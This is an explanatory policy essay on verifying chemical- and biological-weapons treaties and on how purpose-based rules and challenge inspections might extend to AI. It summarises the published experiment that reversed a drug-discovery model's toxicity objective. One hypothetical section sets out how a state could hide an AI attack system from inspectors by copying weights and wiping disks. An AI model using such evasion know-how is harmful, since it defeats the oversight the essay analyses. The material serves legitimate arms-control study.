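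Even so, the members had turned an argument about intentions into a rule about something observable. Spraying equipment and tests of how a mist spreads are much easier to recognise than a police force's motives.

### A drug-discovery model with its objective reversed

Designing weapons by computer tests the criterion before any chemical exists. In 2021 the Spiez Laboratory, Switzerland's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited a small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak at a conference on new technologies and arms control. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, an account of the conference series, reports that such invitations often prompt speakers to consider how others might misuse their work. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, published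 *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* in 2022. The paper describes a thought experiment that turned into a computational proof.

The company's software designs possible drugs by trial and error. One part generates molecules. Other parts, trained on laboratory data, predict each molecule's properties and combine the predictions into a score. The generator then produces more molecules like those that scored well, and the cycle repeats. Leaving out many details, the score for a drug works like this:

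score = predicted usefulness − predicted toxicity

For the experiment, the researchers changed the minus sign to a plus, so that the software selected for toxicity instead of against it. They also steered the search towards molecules resembling the nerve agent VX. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the work took a bit of programming, open-source data, a 2015 Mac and less than six hours of machine time. It produced about 40,000 molecules, including VX, other known chemical weapons and many new structures, some of which were predicted to be more toxic than VX.

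Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of drug design, therefore concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect the software and how many candidates the search then produces, but not that any particular candidate is toxic. The search did produce VX, which was not in the training data, and this is some evidence that the predictions were sound. It would be stronger evidence if the researchers had not pointed the search in that direction. A usable weapon also has to be stable, spread well and be possible to manufacture, and a high toxicity score does not show that a molecule meets any of these requirements.

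For arms control, the modest equipment may matter more than the number of molecules. Running the model on an old desktop computer is a clear case of small-scale deployment, and no limit on large training runs would have applied to it.

### What the OPCW's experts concluded

The OPCW's Director-General set up a group of 15 experts to study AI during 2025. Their final report, *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), cites the experiment as an example of how AI can reduce the expertise needed to look for dangerous molecules. The group notes that software can now plan how to make a chemical as well as suggest which one to make, and that some vendors sell such tools with little or no check on the buyer. In the past, would-be weapon makers also needed practical experience, precursors, specialised equipment and suppliers. The group thinks AI is reducing the need for experience, particularly where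 it directs automated laboratories.

Toxicity predictors are already good enough to be useful. The group cites a model that averaged 87% accuracy across nine toxicity tests on 190,000 chemicals, compared with 81% for the reproducibility of animal tests. Those figures describe chemicals for which test results exist, and a model may do much worse on molecules unlike any in its data. The group also thinks people with little formal chemistry training could increasingly use predictors to pick out toxic candidates. Making those chemicals would still be a large further step.

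The group's 16 recommendations are mostly practical. It wants the OPCW to keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, talk to them about misuse, and develop warning signs for national authorities to look for, such as strange patterns of queries or anonymous access for sensitive work. Several others cover the OPCW's own use of AI, for example to process declarations and train inspectors. The group says the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI.

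### Whether a model can be a chemical weapon

None of the recommendations would have the members decide whether a model, a dataset or a design can itself be a chemical weapon, a question the treaty's wording already partly settles. At an OPCW workshop in Shanghai in June 2025, people from 28 member states had stressed the importance of AI guidelines that fit the Convention, according to the OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025).

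On the ordinary meaning of Article II, a model, a dataset and a list of 40,000 molecular structures all fall outside the definition of a chemical weapon. A file is not a toxic chemical or a precursor, however dangerous the molecule it describes, and it is not a munition because it releases nothing. Software that controlled the spraying of a nerve agent might count as equipment designed for use with a chemical munition, but a program that only proposes molecules has no direct connection with using one.

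What people do with the designs can still break the treaty. Article I forbids members to develop chemical weapons, or to assist anyone "in any way" in an activity the Convention prohibits. A government that runs a design programme as the first stage of making a weapon is developing one, and a government that passes the results to another country's weapons programme is assisting it. National law should cover individuals who do the same. *National Implementation Measures*, by VERTIC, a London organisation that helps governments draft such laws, recommends penalties for assisting and encouraging as well as for making the weapons. Once somebody synthesises an AI-designed molecule for use as a weapon, the full definition of a chemical weapon applies, because it doesn't matter how a toxic chemical came about.

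Two laboratories can therefore hold identical files, one legally and the other in violation of the treaty. Urbina and colleagues wanted to warn people, and research and protection are permitted purposes. The OPCW group recommends using AI to map the molecules around known warfare agents, so that detectors and protective equipment are ready for them. That work would produce a list much like the one a weapons programme would want. The treaty does not specify when such research becomes development.

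### Where a weapons programme becomes visible

Turning a design into a weapon requires obtaining precursors, carrying out the synthesis and testing the product. Each step uses materials and creates waste, and may injure someone or attract a supplier's attention. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, did not need help with design, because the structure of sarin had been public for decades. Even with trained chemists and its own plant, it made an impure product. Neighbours complained of fumes in 1994, and months before the subway attack police found sarin residues in the soil near the cult's compound, though they did not raid it until after the attack.

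A new molecule would be more useful to someone trying to avoid the lists. The OPCW group warns that thousands of relatives of known agents may be similarly lethal and fall outside current controls, and that planning software might find routes to known agents from unlisted precursors. This advantage matters most to governments, which have the chemists to exploit it. Restricting access to data would do little to stop them. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, a July 2026 paper, acknowledges that a state could rebuild the data and models for itself.

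Some laboratories now let customers submit an experiment over the internet and have robots carry it out. The OPCW group cites a count by the research organisation RAND of 15 organisations that run them. The customer need not buy precursors or equipment, so monitoring such purchases may give only a partial picture. Suppose that a secret programme has a 20% chance of exposure when it buys precursors, 20% during synthesis and 30% during testing, and that these chances are independent. The chance of catching it at least once is:

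1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 55%

If remote laboratories cut the chances of exposure during purchasing and synthesis to 5% each, the total chance falls to 37%. But a remote laboratory also keeps records that could expose an illegal order. If it screened orders well enough to catch half the illegal ones, the chance during synthesis would rise to 50% and the total to 67%. These numbers are invented, but they show that remote laboratories could make detection harder or easier, depending mostly on whether anyone requires them to check their customers. A government with its own automated laboratory would avoid that check.

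### The criterion redrafted for AI

An AI version of the criterion, with the same structure as Article II, might read:

> Members shall not develop, hold or use an AI system that can substantially help someone make chemical weapons or break into computer systems, except for permitted purposes, and only as long as the system's design and the scale of its use are consistent with those purposes.

The permitted purposes might be medicine, research, protection against weapons, and testing a network's security with its owner's consent. Like the Convention, this rule would ban possession except for permitted purposes, so it would be a capability restriction for some holders and a use restriction for everyone else. The table shows how the rule would apply to a toxicity predictor and to a security-testing agent, an AI system that looks for ways into a network so that the owner can close them.

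| Part of the test | Toxic chemical | Toxicity predictor | Security-testing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Industry, medicine, protection | Safer drugs, better detectors | Testing with the owner's consent |
| Suspicious type | Nerve agent loaded in a shell | Search that rewards toxicity | Tools for causing damage or hiding from the owner |
| Honest holders of that type | Almost none | Defence laboratories | Some professional testers |
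| Suspicious quantity | Tonnes where grams would do | None, since one copy is enough | Many networks with no record of consent |
| Best outward sign | Stocks and munitions | Synthesis of the results | The owner's answer when asked |

The toxicity predictor easily passes the first part of the test, since drug companies and regulators have good reasons to own one. An inspector could learn very little from its design, because the predictor in Urbina's experiment could serve either search with a small change to the program around it. The inspector might look for saved lists of the most toxic candidates, but defence laboratories would have those too. If half of honest defence laboratories and nearly all weapons laboratories keep such a list, the likelihood ratio is about 2, and finding one raises a 5% suspicion to less than 10%, compared with 96% after finding ten tonnes of nerve agent.

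Quantity worked well as a test of purpose for chemicals because a weapons programme needs far more of them than a research laboratory does. It doesn't work for AI models, because a weapons programme needs only one copy and can make a thousand in minutes. There is also less warning. A government needs months to accumulate tonnes of a chemical, which gives others time to notice, whereas a researcher can reverse an AI model's objective in an afternoon. Theft is harder to detect because copying a model leaves the original in place, while stealing nerve agent shrinks the stock. Inspectors can watch a furnace destroy a shell, but watching someone delete a file doesn't show them whether other copies exist.

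This is why the redrafted rule refers to the scale of use. Inspectors could ask how many searches a laboratory ran and what it did with the results. The OPCW group suggests warning signs of this kind, which could work where a company runs the software for its customers and keeps records. They would fail with an open-weight model run on the user's own computer, because the suspect would hold the only records.

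The same rule is easier to apply to the security-testing agent, because its permitted purpose depends on someone else's consent. A professional tester has the network owner's consent, usually in writing, and an inspector can ask the owner about it without examining any software. An attack on a power company that never agreed to a test is very strong evidence of a forbidden purpose. The drafters could go further, as the OPCW's members did with aerosols, and declare that running such an agent against a network without the owner's consent is never consistent with security testing.

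But consent helps only after the agent has reached someone's network and someone has noticed. A military unit could keep the agent for a future war, test it on copies of foreign systems in its own laboratory and describe the work as defence. Until the unit used the agent, an inspector would find the same software and the same kind of test networks that an honest defender has. A chemical weapons programme at a similar stage would normally have made at least a little of the chemical.

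### For and against purpose-based rules

The best argument for defining weapons by purpose is that the definition does not go out of date. Trapp calls the criterion "future proof" because it covers chemicals that nobody has discovered yet. In March 2018, would-be assassins in Salisbury used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that was not on any of the Convention's schedules but was still a chemical weapon under the Convention. The members then amended Schedule 1, but the new entries did not take effect until June 2020. A treaty that named forbidden AI models would go out of date much faster, since developers release new models every few months and anyone can alter an open-weight model.

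Critics reply that nobody can observe a purpose, and that a government will always claim a permitted one. AI may make such claims more believable. Alexander Ghionis of the Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological weapons, warned OPCW members about this in 2025. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence and Challenges to the Convention* (Ghionis, 2025) uses the term "creeping legitimisation" for the gradual acceptance of work that tests the treaty's limits. Large-scale computer searches for toxic molecules could become an example if enough defence laboratories run them and each points to the others as justification.

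The critics are right about detection, and the Convention's drafters seem to have agreed, since they did not rely on the purpose criterion to find violations. They gave inspectors lists of chemicals and tonnages to check, and used the criterion to establish that an activity was illegal once someone had found it. The Biological Weapons Convention has much the same criterion but no inspectors. A ban on using AI to design chemical weapons could use the existing lists and inspections once someone makes the chemical, but a ban on AI for cyberattack would have no such production stage to inspect.

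Even for chemicals, routine inspections cover only sites that governments have declared. If a member state suspects an undeclared site, the Convention lets it demand a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to any place in another member state.

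## Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

During negotiations over the Convention in 1984, the United States proposed allowing inspections almost anywhere and at almost any time. By 1991, when a treaty was close, American officials had begun to worry about foreign inspectors entering their own most secret sites, and the United States backed a slower, more restricted procedure.

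Article IX of the Convention establishes the right to a challenge inspection, and Part X of the Verification Annex sets the timetable. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces Article IX on its page *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and Part X on its page *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

### From the request to the report

A government that suspects a violation can first ask the accused state for an explanation, due within ten days, or immediately request a challenge inspection. It sends the request to the OPCW's Director-General and Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states. The request must name the accused state, describe the type and size of the site, and give the information behind the suspicion. The accuser can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors travel, which leaves less time for a leak.

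A challenge inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all the Council's members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. That takes 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If inspections instead needed a majority in favour, 21 abstentions would be enough to block one.

The Director-General must tell the accused state the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due to land. The table gives the deadline for each later step at an undeclared site, assuming the state gets only 12 hours' notice.

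| Hours after notice | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 | Inspectors arrive at the point of entry |
| 24 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 | The host accepts the accuser's boundary for the site or proposes another |
| 48 | Inspectors reach the boundary and start watching the exits |
| 120 | Inspectors get inside |
| 204 | Inspectors leave, unless the host agrees to a longer stay |

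Most of the delay comes from arguments over the boundary. The host may propose a larger area that contains the one the accuser drew, and the two sides can negotiate at the site for up to 72 hours. If they fail to agree, the host's boundary stands, but the host must still give access inside the accuser's original one by hour 120. The host can therefore delay inspectors by arguing but can't exempt a building. Inspectors should get into most sites that the government has already declared within about 39 hours. The procedure is slowest at the undeclared sites where a secret programme is most likely to be.

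Exit monitoring limits what the host can do before inspectors enter the site. Once inspectors reach the boundary, they can film the exits, keep traffic logs and check departing vehicles, although the host may restrict what they see inside the vehicles. They can also take air, soil and wastewater samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary. They may not search people who leave or their private cars. Nobody has to record anything during the first 24 hours after notice.

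The staff of a chemical weapons programme would find it hard to remove all the evidence in that day. They could drive the shells away, but cleaning the drains, pipes and soil would take much longer. In August 2025, inspectors in Syria sampled buried, decaying barrels, and laboratories still found a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

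The inspectors write a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office. The host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection and can ask the OPCW to remove secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The final version is due within 30 days and must state how much access the host gave. The Council then considers whether the accused broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. An accuser that abused this right may have to pay part of the cost of the inspection.

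### How managed access protects secrets

*Managed access* means agreed limits on what inspectors may see at a site. The host has to let them in, but it can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a sample of buildings that they choose. It must also make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

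The host can also restrict chemical analysis to checking for listed chemicals and their breakdown products. At a plant that makes a secret rocket fuel, a full analysis of a swab could reveal the formula. A yes-or-no result for nerve agents would give the inspectors the information they came for without revealing it. But an analysis limited to listed chemicals would miss an unlisted agent that the Convention's purpose test still bans.

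Inspecting only a sample of buildings protects secrets, but it has a more obvious drawback. If a base has 20 buildings and the inspectors may enter any five, they have a 75% chance of missing a single hidden workshop, unless the accuser knows which building to name.

In a June 2009 exercise in Norway, Britain and Norway tried using managed access to verify the dismantling of a nuclear weapon (UK-Norway Initiative, 2010). Norway played a nuclear-armed state, and a British team played the visiting inspectors. Such exercises help work out procedures, but two friendly governments can't learn much from them about how a host with something to hide would behave.

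### Why nobody has requested one

No member had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the Convention took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No member had requested the Convention's formal investigation of an alleged attack either. Governments instead asked for improvised missions in Britain, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and Ukraine.

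The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) describes newer cases that followed the same pattern. Ukraine invited technical teams to its territory, and they confirmed that samples from the battlefield contained CS, a riot control agent that the Convention forbids as a method of warfare. The states involved held consultations over alleged chemical attacks in Sudan. Five European governments wrote to the OPCW that samples from the body of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, showed that he had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog. In the Ukraine and Navalny cases, the evidence came from the victim's side and nobody had to enter the accused state's laboratories.

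The OPCW's staff cannot make up for the members' reluctance. The Director-General told the Council in October 2025 that the staff have no power to start an investigation (OPCW, 2025).

Governments rarely explain why they did not request a challenge inspection, so the usual explanations are inferences from the treaty's incentives. Governments may fear making a false accusation, since the Council formally reviews whether each request was abusive. They may also fear exposing intelligence sources. The accuser has to provide the information behind its suspicion, and the accused state receives the request and might use it to identify those sources. They may fear retaliation too, because the accused state can demand an inspection of the accuser's defence laboratories.

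An accuser may also expect the inspectors to find nothing. Suppose it is 80% sure of a violation and thinks inspectors would have a 25% chance of finding proof. A clean report should lower its confidence only to 75%, but the accused government would tell the world that it had been cleared.

The last explanation fits Syria best. Western governments had already accused Damascus in public, so they can't have been very afraid of making the accusation. In April 2018, after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three governments should have requested an inspection instead. But a few months earlier, OPCW inspectors had visited one of the targets, a research centre in Damascus, under a special order from the Council,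 and had reported no forbidden activity. The three governments were prepared to bomb the centre despite that report, so they had little reason to ask for another.

The counter-argument is that the right to request a challenge inspection deters violations even if nobody uses it. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2022) calls these inspections "key deterrent elements" of the Convention. The argument has some merit, because a government that might have to open any building within five days has a reason to keep its secret work small and easy to move, which makes a large arsenal harder to build. But this effect is hard to measure, because nobody can count the programmes that governments decided not to start.

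Still, a threat deters less when nobody has carried it out for decades. If a would-be violator puts the chance of a request at 2% a year and the chance that inspectors then find proof at 30%, it will estimate its risk of exposure over ten years at about 6%. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged member states to set a precedent by requesting a challenge inspection. Many are not ready to receive one. By May 2025, 51 had not designated a point of entry for inspectors and 107 had provided no information on radio frequencies, in each case only four fewer than in 2022.

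### What the OPCW did in Syria

Syria declared its chemical weapons in 2013, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities and all the chemicals removed from the country. Finding out what Syria had not declared was much harder. From 2014, the OPCW's Declaration Assessment Team looked for gaps and contradictions in the Syrian account. It raised 26 issues, some of them involving large quantities of warfare agents and munitions, and by May 2026 the OPCW had resolved seven. Year after year, the OPCW reported that it could not consider the declaration accurate and complete. Syria had in fact left weapons out of it, but the OPCW did not know where they were.

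The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission established whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons, but not who had used them. A joint OPCW-UN team named culprits until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018, the OPCW's members voted to set up the Investigation and Identification Team, which names those responsible when it has "reasonable grounds" to believe they did it. This standard is lower than a criminal court's proof beyond reasonable doubt and does not correspond to any fixed probability.

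By January 2026 the team had published five reports covering seven incidents. It blamed government forces for six of them and the Islamic State group for the other. In its fifth report, the team concluded that a government helicopter had dropped the cylinder that fell on a cave system in the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016 and injured 35 people. The investigation took 21 months, and the report came out more than nine years after the attack.

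These findings had mild consequences. In July 2020, the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017, along with any chemical weapons it still held. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the members suspended some of its rights in the organisation, including the right to vote.

Syrian rebels overthrew the government in December 2024, and the new authorities invited the inspectors in. By May 2026 the inspectors had visited more than 20 places, interviewed scientists from the old programme and received tens of thousands of pages of documents. They also had information about more than 100 undeclared locations that might have been involved in the programme. That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of these locations in the north and centre of the country. Abdulghany, in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the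 Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, puts the number at more than 70 and says the teams also found sarin ingredients and hexamine, a stabiliser that had already linked the old government's sarin to earlier attacks. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

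The discovery also supports the earlier attributions. Some of the rockets are the type that hit Ghouta in 2013 (UN Geneva, 2026). According to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, the bombs match those used in two towns in 2017, including Ltamenah, whose bombing the Investigation and Identification Team had attributed to the Syrian air force in 2020. The rebels, whom Syria and Russia had blamed, had no air force. Russia remains unconvinced, and its delegate to the Security Council questioned how quickly the OPCW assigned blame for the new finds (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026).

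A challenge inspection probably would not have found the weapons sooner without much better intelligence. The Council had already allowed inspectors in 2013 to visit any site in Syria that another member identified as part of the programme, so the main obstacle was knowing where to look. Even when insiders helped inspectors choose where to go, at least four of the places they visited were sites that Syria might have had to declare, according to the OPCW's report of May 2026. A request to inspect one site from the same list would probably have led to an empty building.

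Evidence can also disappear while a government is cooperating. In August 2025, former officials told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, which might have counted as chemical weapons. The inspectors asked the authorities to keep them in place, but security problems delayed the visit. When the team arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The team found what may have been pieces of them at the scrapyard, and the government opened an investigation. Five months was ample time for either carelessness or concealment, whereas a challenge inspection would have allowed five days.

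### The same timetable for one rack of servers

A hypothetical AI treaty bans autonomous cyberattacks and copies Article IX word for word. One member suspects that another is running an attack system from an office used by its military intelligence service. The system's four servers, with 32 AI chips in total, fit in a single rack about the size of a large refrigerator. The system draws about 40 kilowatts, while the smallest data centres that satellites reliably detect draw 250 times as much.

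The model's weights might take up one terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a packet of chewing gum. At one gigabyte a second, copying them takes about 17 minutes. If the original disks are encrypted, the staff can make the data unreadable in seconds by destroying the key. They could therefore save the model and erase the evidence more than 11 hours before the inspectors landed.

The exit rules cover only vehicles, so an employee could carry the drive past the inspectors in a pocket as late as hour 100, and nobody would have the right to search them. The rules don't cover data either, which could leave through the building's network cable at any time. The inspectors could still take soil and air samples outside the fence, but these samples would contain no information about software.

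By hour 120, when the inspectors had to be let in, the evidence might look like this:

| Evidence | What inspectors could secure | What could be gone | What the host may protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, serial numbers, cabling | Disks, or the whole rack | Other classified equipment |
| Model and logs | Whatever is still on the disks | Nearly everything | Intelligence files, unrelated software |
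| Staff | Interviews, with officials present | Key people, sent elsewhere | Identities and other duties |
| Power records | The electricity supplier's readings | The building's own readings | Power use of other equipment |
| Purchase records | The seller's invoices | The buyer's copies | Other suppliers and orders |

Records held by outsiders are the most likely to survive, but inspectors can learn little from them about how the chips were used. A rack running at full power uses about 29,000 kilowatt-hours a month, and the electricity supplier's readings might confirm that it had been busy since spring, but it would use the same amount if it were translating documents. The seller's invoices could show when the chips arrived, but not what they were used for. Staff would know what the rack was for, but few would say so in front of their own government's officials.

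Managed access would make an AI inspection even harder, because it lets the host cover its computers and log them off. This hardly hinders inspectors at a chemical plant, where the evidence is in the pipes and tanks, but inspectors checking AI restrictions would need to examine the computers themselves. The host might have good reasons for restricting access, since the same disks could hold stolen foreign documents, the names of intelligence agents and software flaws that nobody else knows about.

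The agreed code that Harack describes could do the job of the yes-or-no chemical test by searching the disks and reporting only whether they held a banned system. But this would work only if the host left the real disks in place and the drafters defined a banned system precisely enough for a program to recognise it.

Suppose that 95% of violators would clear the rack in time. Finding nothing would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.95 and lower a 40% suspicion to 39%. Finding new disks would be more informative. If 60% of violators and 20% of honest intelligence services would replace their disks before foreign inspectors arrived, the ratio would be 3 and the suspicion would rise to 67%. A government might privately act on that, but it would struggle to persuade 40 other governments that new disks proved a treaty violation.

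A shorter timetable would not help much, because even one hour's notice is longer than the 17 minutes it takes to copy the model. Evidence from before the notice would be more useful. An informant might have photographed the rack and written down the serial numbers of its 32 chips. If the inspectors found the same numbers, they would have good reason to believe that the informant had been in the room, and some reason to believe the rest of the informant's account.

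## The Biological Weapons Convention and the hidden Soviet programme

In 1989 an informant exposed one of the largest arms control violations in history, a Soviet programme to make weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and had been breaking it ever since. Other members could not demand an inspection, because the Convention does not provide for any.

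### Why the treaty has no inspectors

The Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans germs and toxins depending on their purpose, as the chemical treaty later did with chemicals. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Since 1987 members have been expected to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks, but many send nothing and nobody checks the reports.

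The drafters deliberately left out inspectors. A weapons programme can start from a single vial because germs multiply, and it can use the same fermenters as a vaccine factory. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, notes that early efforts at control even considered restrictions on breweries. Britain, which proposed the treaty in 1969, doubted that any inspectorate could tell legal work from illegal work, and the Soviet Union had long refused to admit foreign inspectors. The British draft included UN investigations of alleged use, but the United States and the Soviet Union dropped them from the text they agreed in 1971.

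The United States accepted a ban without verification because it had little to lose. In November 1969 President Nixon had already limited American biological weapons work to defence and ordered the stocks destroyed, as *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts. His advisers saw biological weapons as unreliable and unnecessary for a nuclear power, so even an unverified promise from other countries looked like a gain.

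It was a mistake to assume that Soviet leaders thought the same. From about 1973 they expanded their programme under the cover of Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and medicines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later estimated that it employed about 30,000 people.

### Tainted meat in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began dying of anthrax. Reports reached the Western press early in 1980, and the US government asked Moscow for an explanation. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten or handled meat from infected animals. American officials suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city.

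The Soviet explanation, that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak, was plausible. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) notes that the region's livestock had had anthrax since before the 1917 revolution, and that sheep and cattle south of the city died of it that spring. The authorities put up posters warning against uninspected meat and burned the meat they found at checkpoints. But contaminated meat did not easily explain why fire crews had washed buildings and trees.

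Outside experts disagreed for more than a decade. Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had challenged the yellow rain charge, spent years asking to visit the city. The Soviet government instead let him talk to doctors in Moscow in 1986, and two of them toured the United States in 1988. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, with no inhaled anthrax. Meselson and the colleagues who heard them thought the account plausible but wanted more evidence, particularly from autopsies. The US government's suspicion was correct this time, although Meselson had been right to doubt its claims about yellow rain.

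### A defector, and visits to the laboratories

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 during a business trip to Paris. He told British intelligence that Biopreparat's civilian work was largely a cover, and that its scientists were developing plague that antibiotics could not treat. He gave Western governments their first detailed inside account of the programme, 17 years after the Soviet Union had signed the Convention. But he brought no samples, and he knew much less about the armed forces' own laboratories than about Biopreparat.

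The British and American governments raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 specialists from both countries visited four Biopreparat institutes. They saw far more fermentation capacity than the stated research seemed to need, and a chamber built for testing explosions. At a virus institute in Siberia, an employee mentioned work on smallpox, but managers then denied it. The visitors left convinced that the programme was offensive. But they had found no weapons, and their hosts had had months to clean up.

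Soviet specialists paid a return visit to American sites that December. Alibek was among them, and by his own account he believed that the United States had a secret programme like his own until he saw the sites. He moved to the United States in 1992 and described Biopreparat in much more detail than Pasechnik could.

In September 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits, but these stopped after a few rounds because the governments could not agree on access to military sites. Foreign inspectors never entered Compound 19. The US government still accuses Russia of keeping an offensive programme, and Russia denies it.

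### The admission and the map

In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, acknowledged the secret programme and ordered an end to it. That May a newspaper quoted him as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause" of the outbreak. This was the most authoritative statement yet, but he gave no details. The head of his disarmament committee then said he doubted the infection had come from the military site.

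The pathologists who examined the dead in Sverdlovsk in 1979 had kept better evidence, in the form of tissue and notes, and in 1993 they published their findings from 42 autopsies. According to *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak*, the bodies consistently showed the damage to lymph nodes in the chest that inhaled anthrax causes. Only nine had inflamed lymph nodes in the abdomen, where infected meat should have done most of its harm.

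Meselson's team finally reached the city in June 1992. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from a list of 68 dead whose families the government had compensated, gravestones, autopsy notes and interviews with relatives. They knew where 66 patients had lived and worked, and mapped where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty of the 66 locations were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

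The team dated the leak to Monday 2 April. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes that began that day at a base next to Compound 19. The first known patient fell ill on 4 April. Records from the city's airport show that between those dates, the wind blew along the line of victims only on the Monday. For the rest of April, it blew from that direction in fewer than 2% of readings.

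Contaminated meat would not explain why the cases followed the wind, so the map was extremely strong evidence against the Soviet account. It also explained the sick animals that had seemed to support the meat story, since the same cloud of spores had killed them.

The study took until 1994, 15 years after the outbreak, and on its own it did not prove a treaty violation. Officials at Compound 19 said they had been working on a better vaccine, which the Convention allows. The leak may have contained as little as several milligrams of spores, according to *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting*, and a vaccine laboratory could have good reason to hold that much. The map showed where the spores came from, but it took insiders such as Alibek to explain why the Soviet programme had them.

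### The protocol that failed in 2001

After these revelations, the Convention's members spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections. Under the 2001 draft, governments would have declared their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain other sites. International staff would have visited some declared sites at random and others to clear up questions. A member could also have requested an investigation of a suspicious site or outbreak.

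On 25 July 2001 the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that amendments could not save it. The American government argued that the visits would not catch cheats, because a small weapons laboratory could operate in any building and look like ordinary research. It also argued that the visits would harm honest countries. Inspectors might learn trade secrets from drug companies, which had lobbied hard against intrusive visits, and inspections of biodefence laboratories could show an enemy which germs the United States was unable to stop.

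Washington had some evidence for the first claim. In 1999 and 2000, a Pentagon project called Bacchus built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert with commercially available equipment to see whether anyone would notice. The project cost about $1.6 million and produced harmless relatives of anthrax. When American journalists revealed it in September 2001, critics pointed out that such defensive work would have alarmed Washington if another country had done it in secret.

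European governments and other supporters replied that the protocol would have made cheating riskier and more expensive, though nobody had promised it would catch every cheat. A government that hid a weapons programme in its best laboratories would have had to expect visits. Managed access would have protected secrets, they argued, as it does at chemical plants. They also complained that American negotiators had themselves insisted on many of the limits that made the visits weak.

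The American argument was right about a project the size of Bacchus, but it was less convincing as a reason to have no inspections at all, because the worst known violation had been enormous. Biopreparat had large plants and high-security laboratories, many of which Moscow would have had to declare. A few days at four of its institutes convinced the visitors of 1991, although Pasechnik had told them what to look for.

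### AI as the inspector, and the talks of 2026

The United States showed little interest in verification for the next 24 years. Then, on 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant" and urges other members to use the political opening and not dwell on the missing technical details.

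The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* reports that the US government published no plan after the speech and submitted no paper to the members' meetings in December. Instead, it held a lunchtime event in Geneva. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed several questions, including "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official who gave the main speech there, suggested using AI to help governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification only at the end, without connecting it to AI.

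These uses might be worthwhile, since AI can sort through evidence faster than people can. But they don't address the Convention's main weakness, which is that it gives nobody the right to enter a laboratory and collect evidence.

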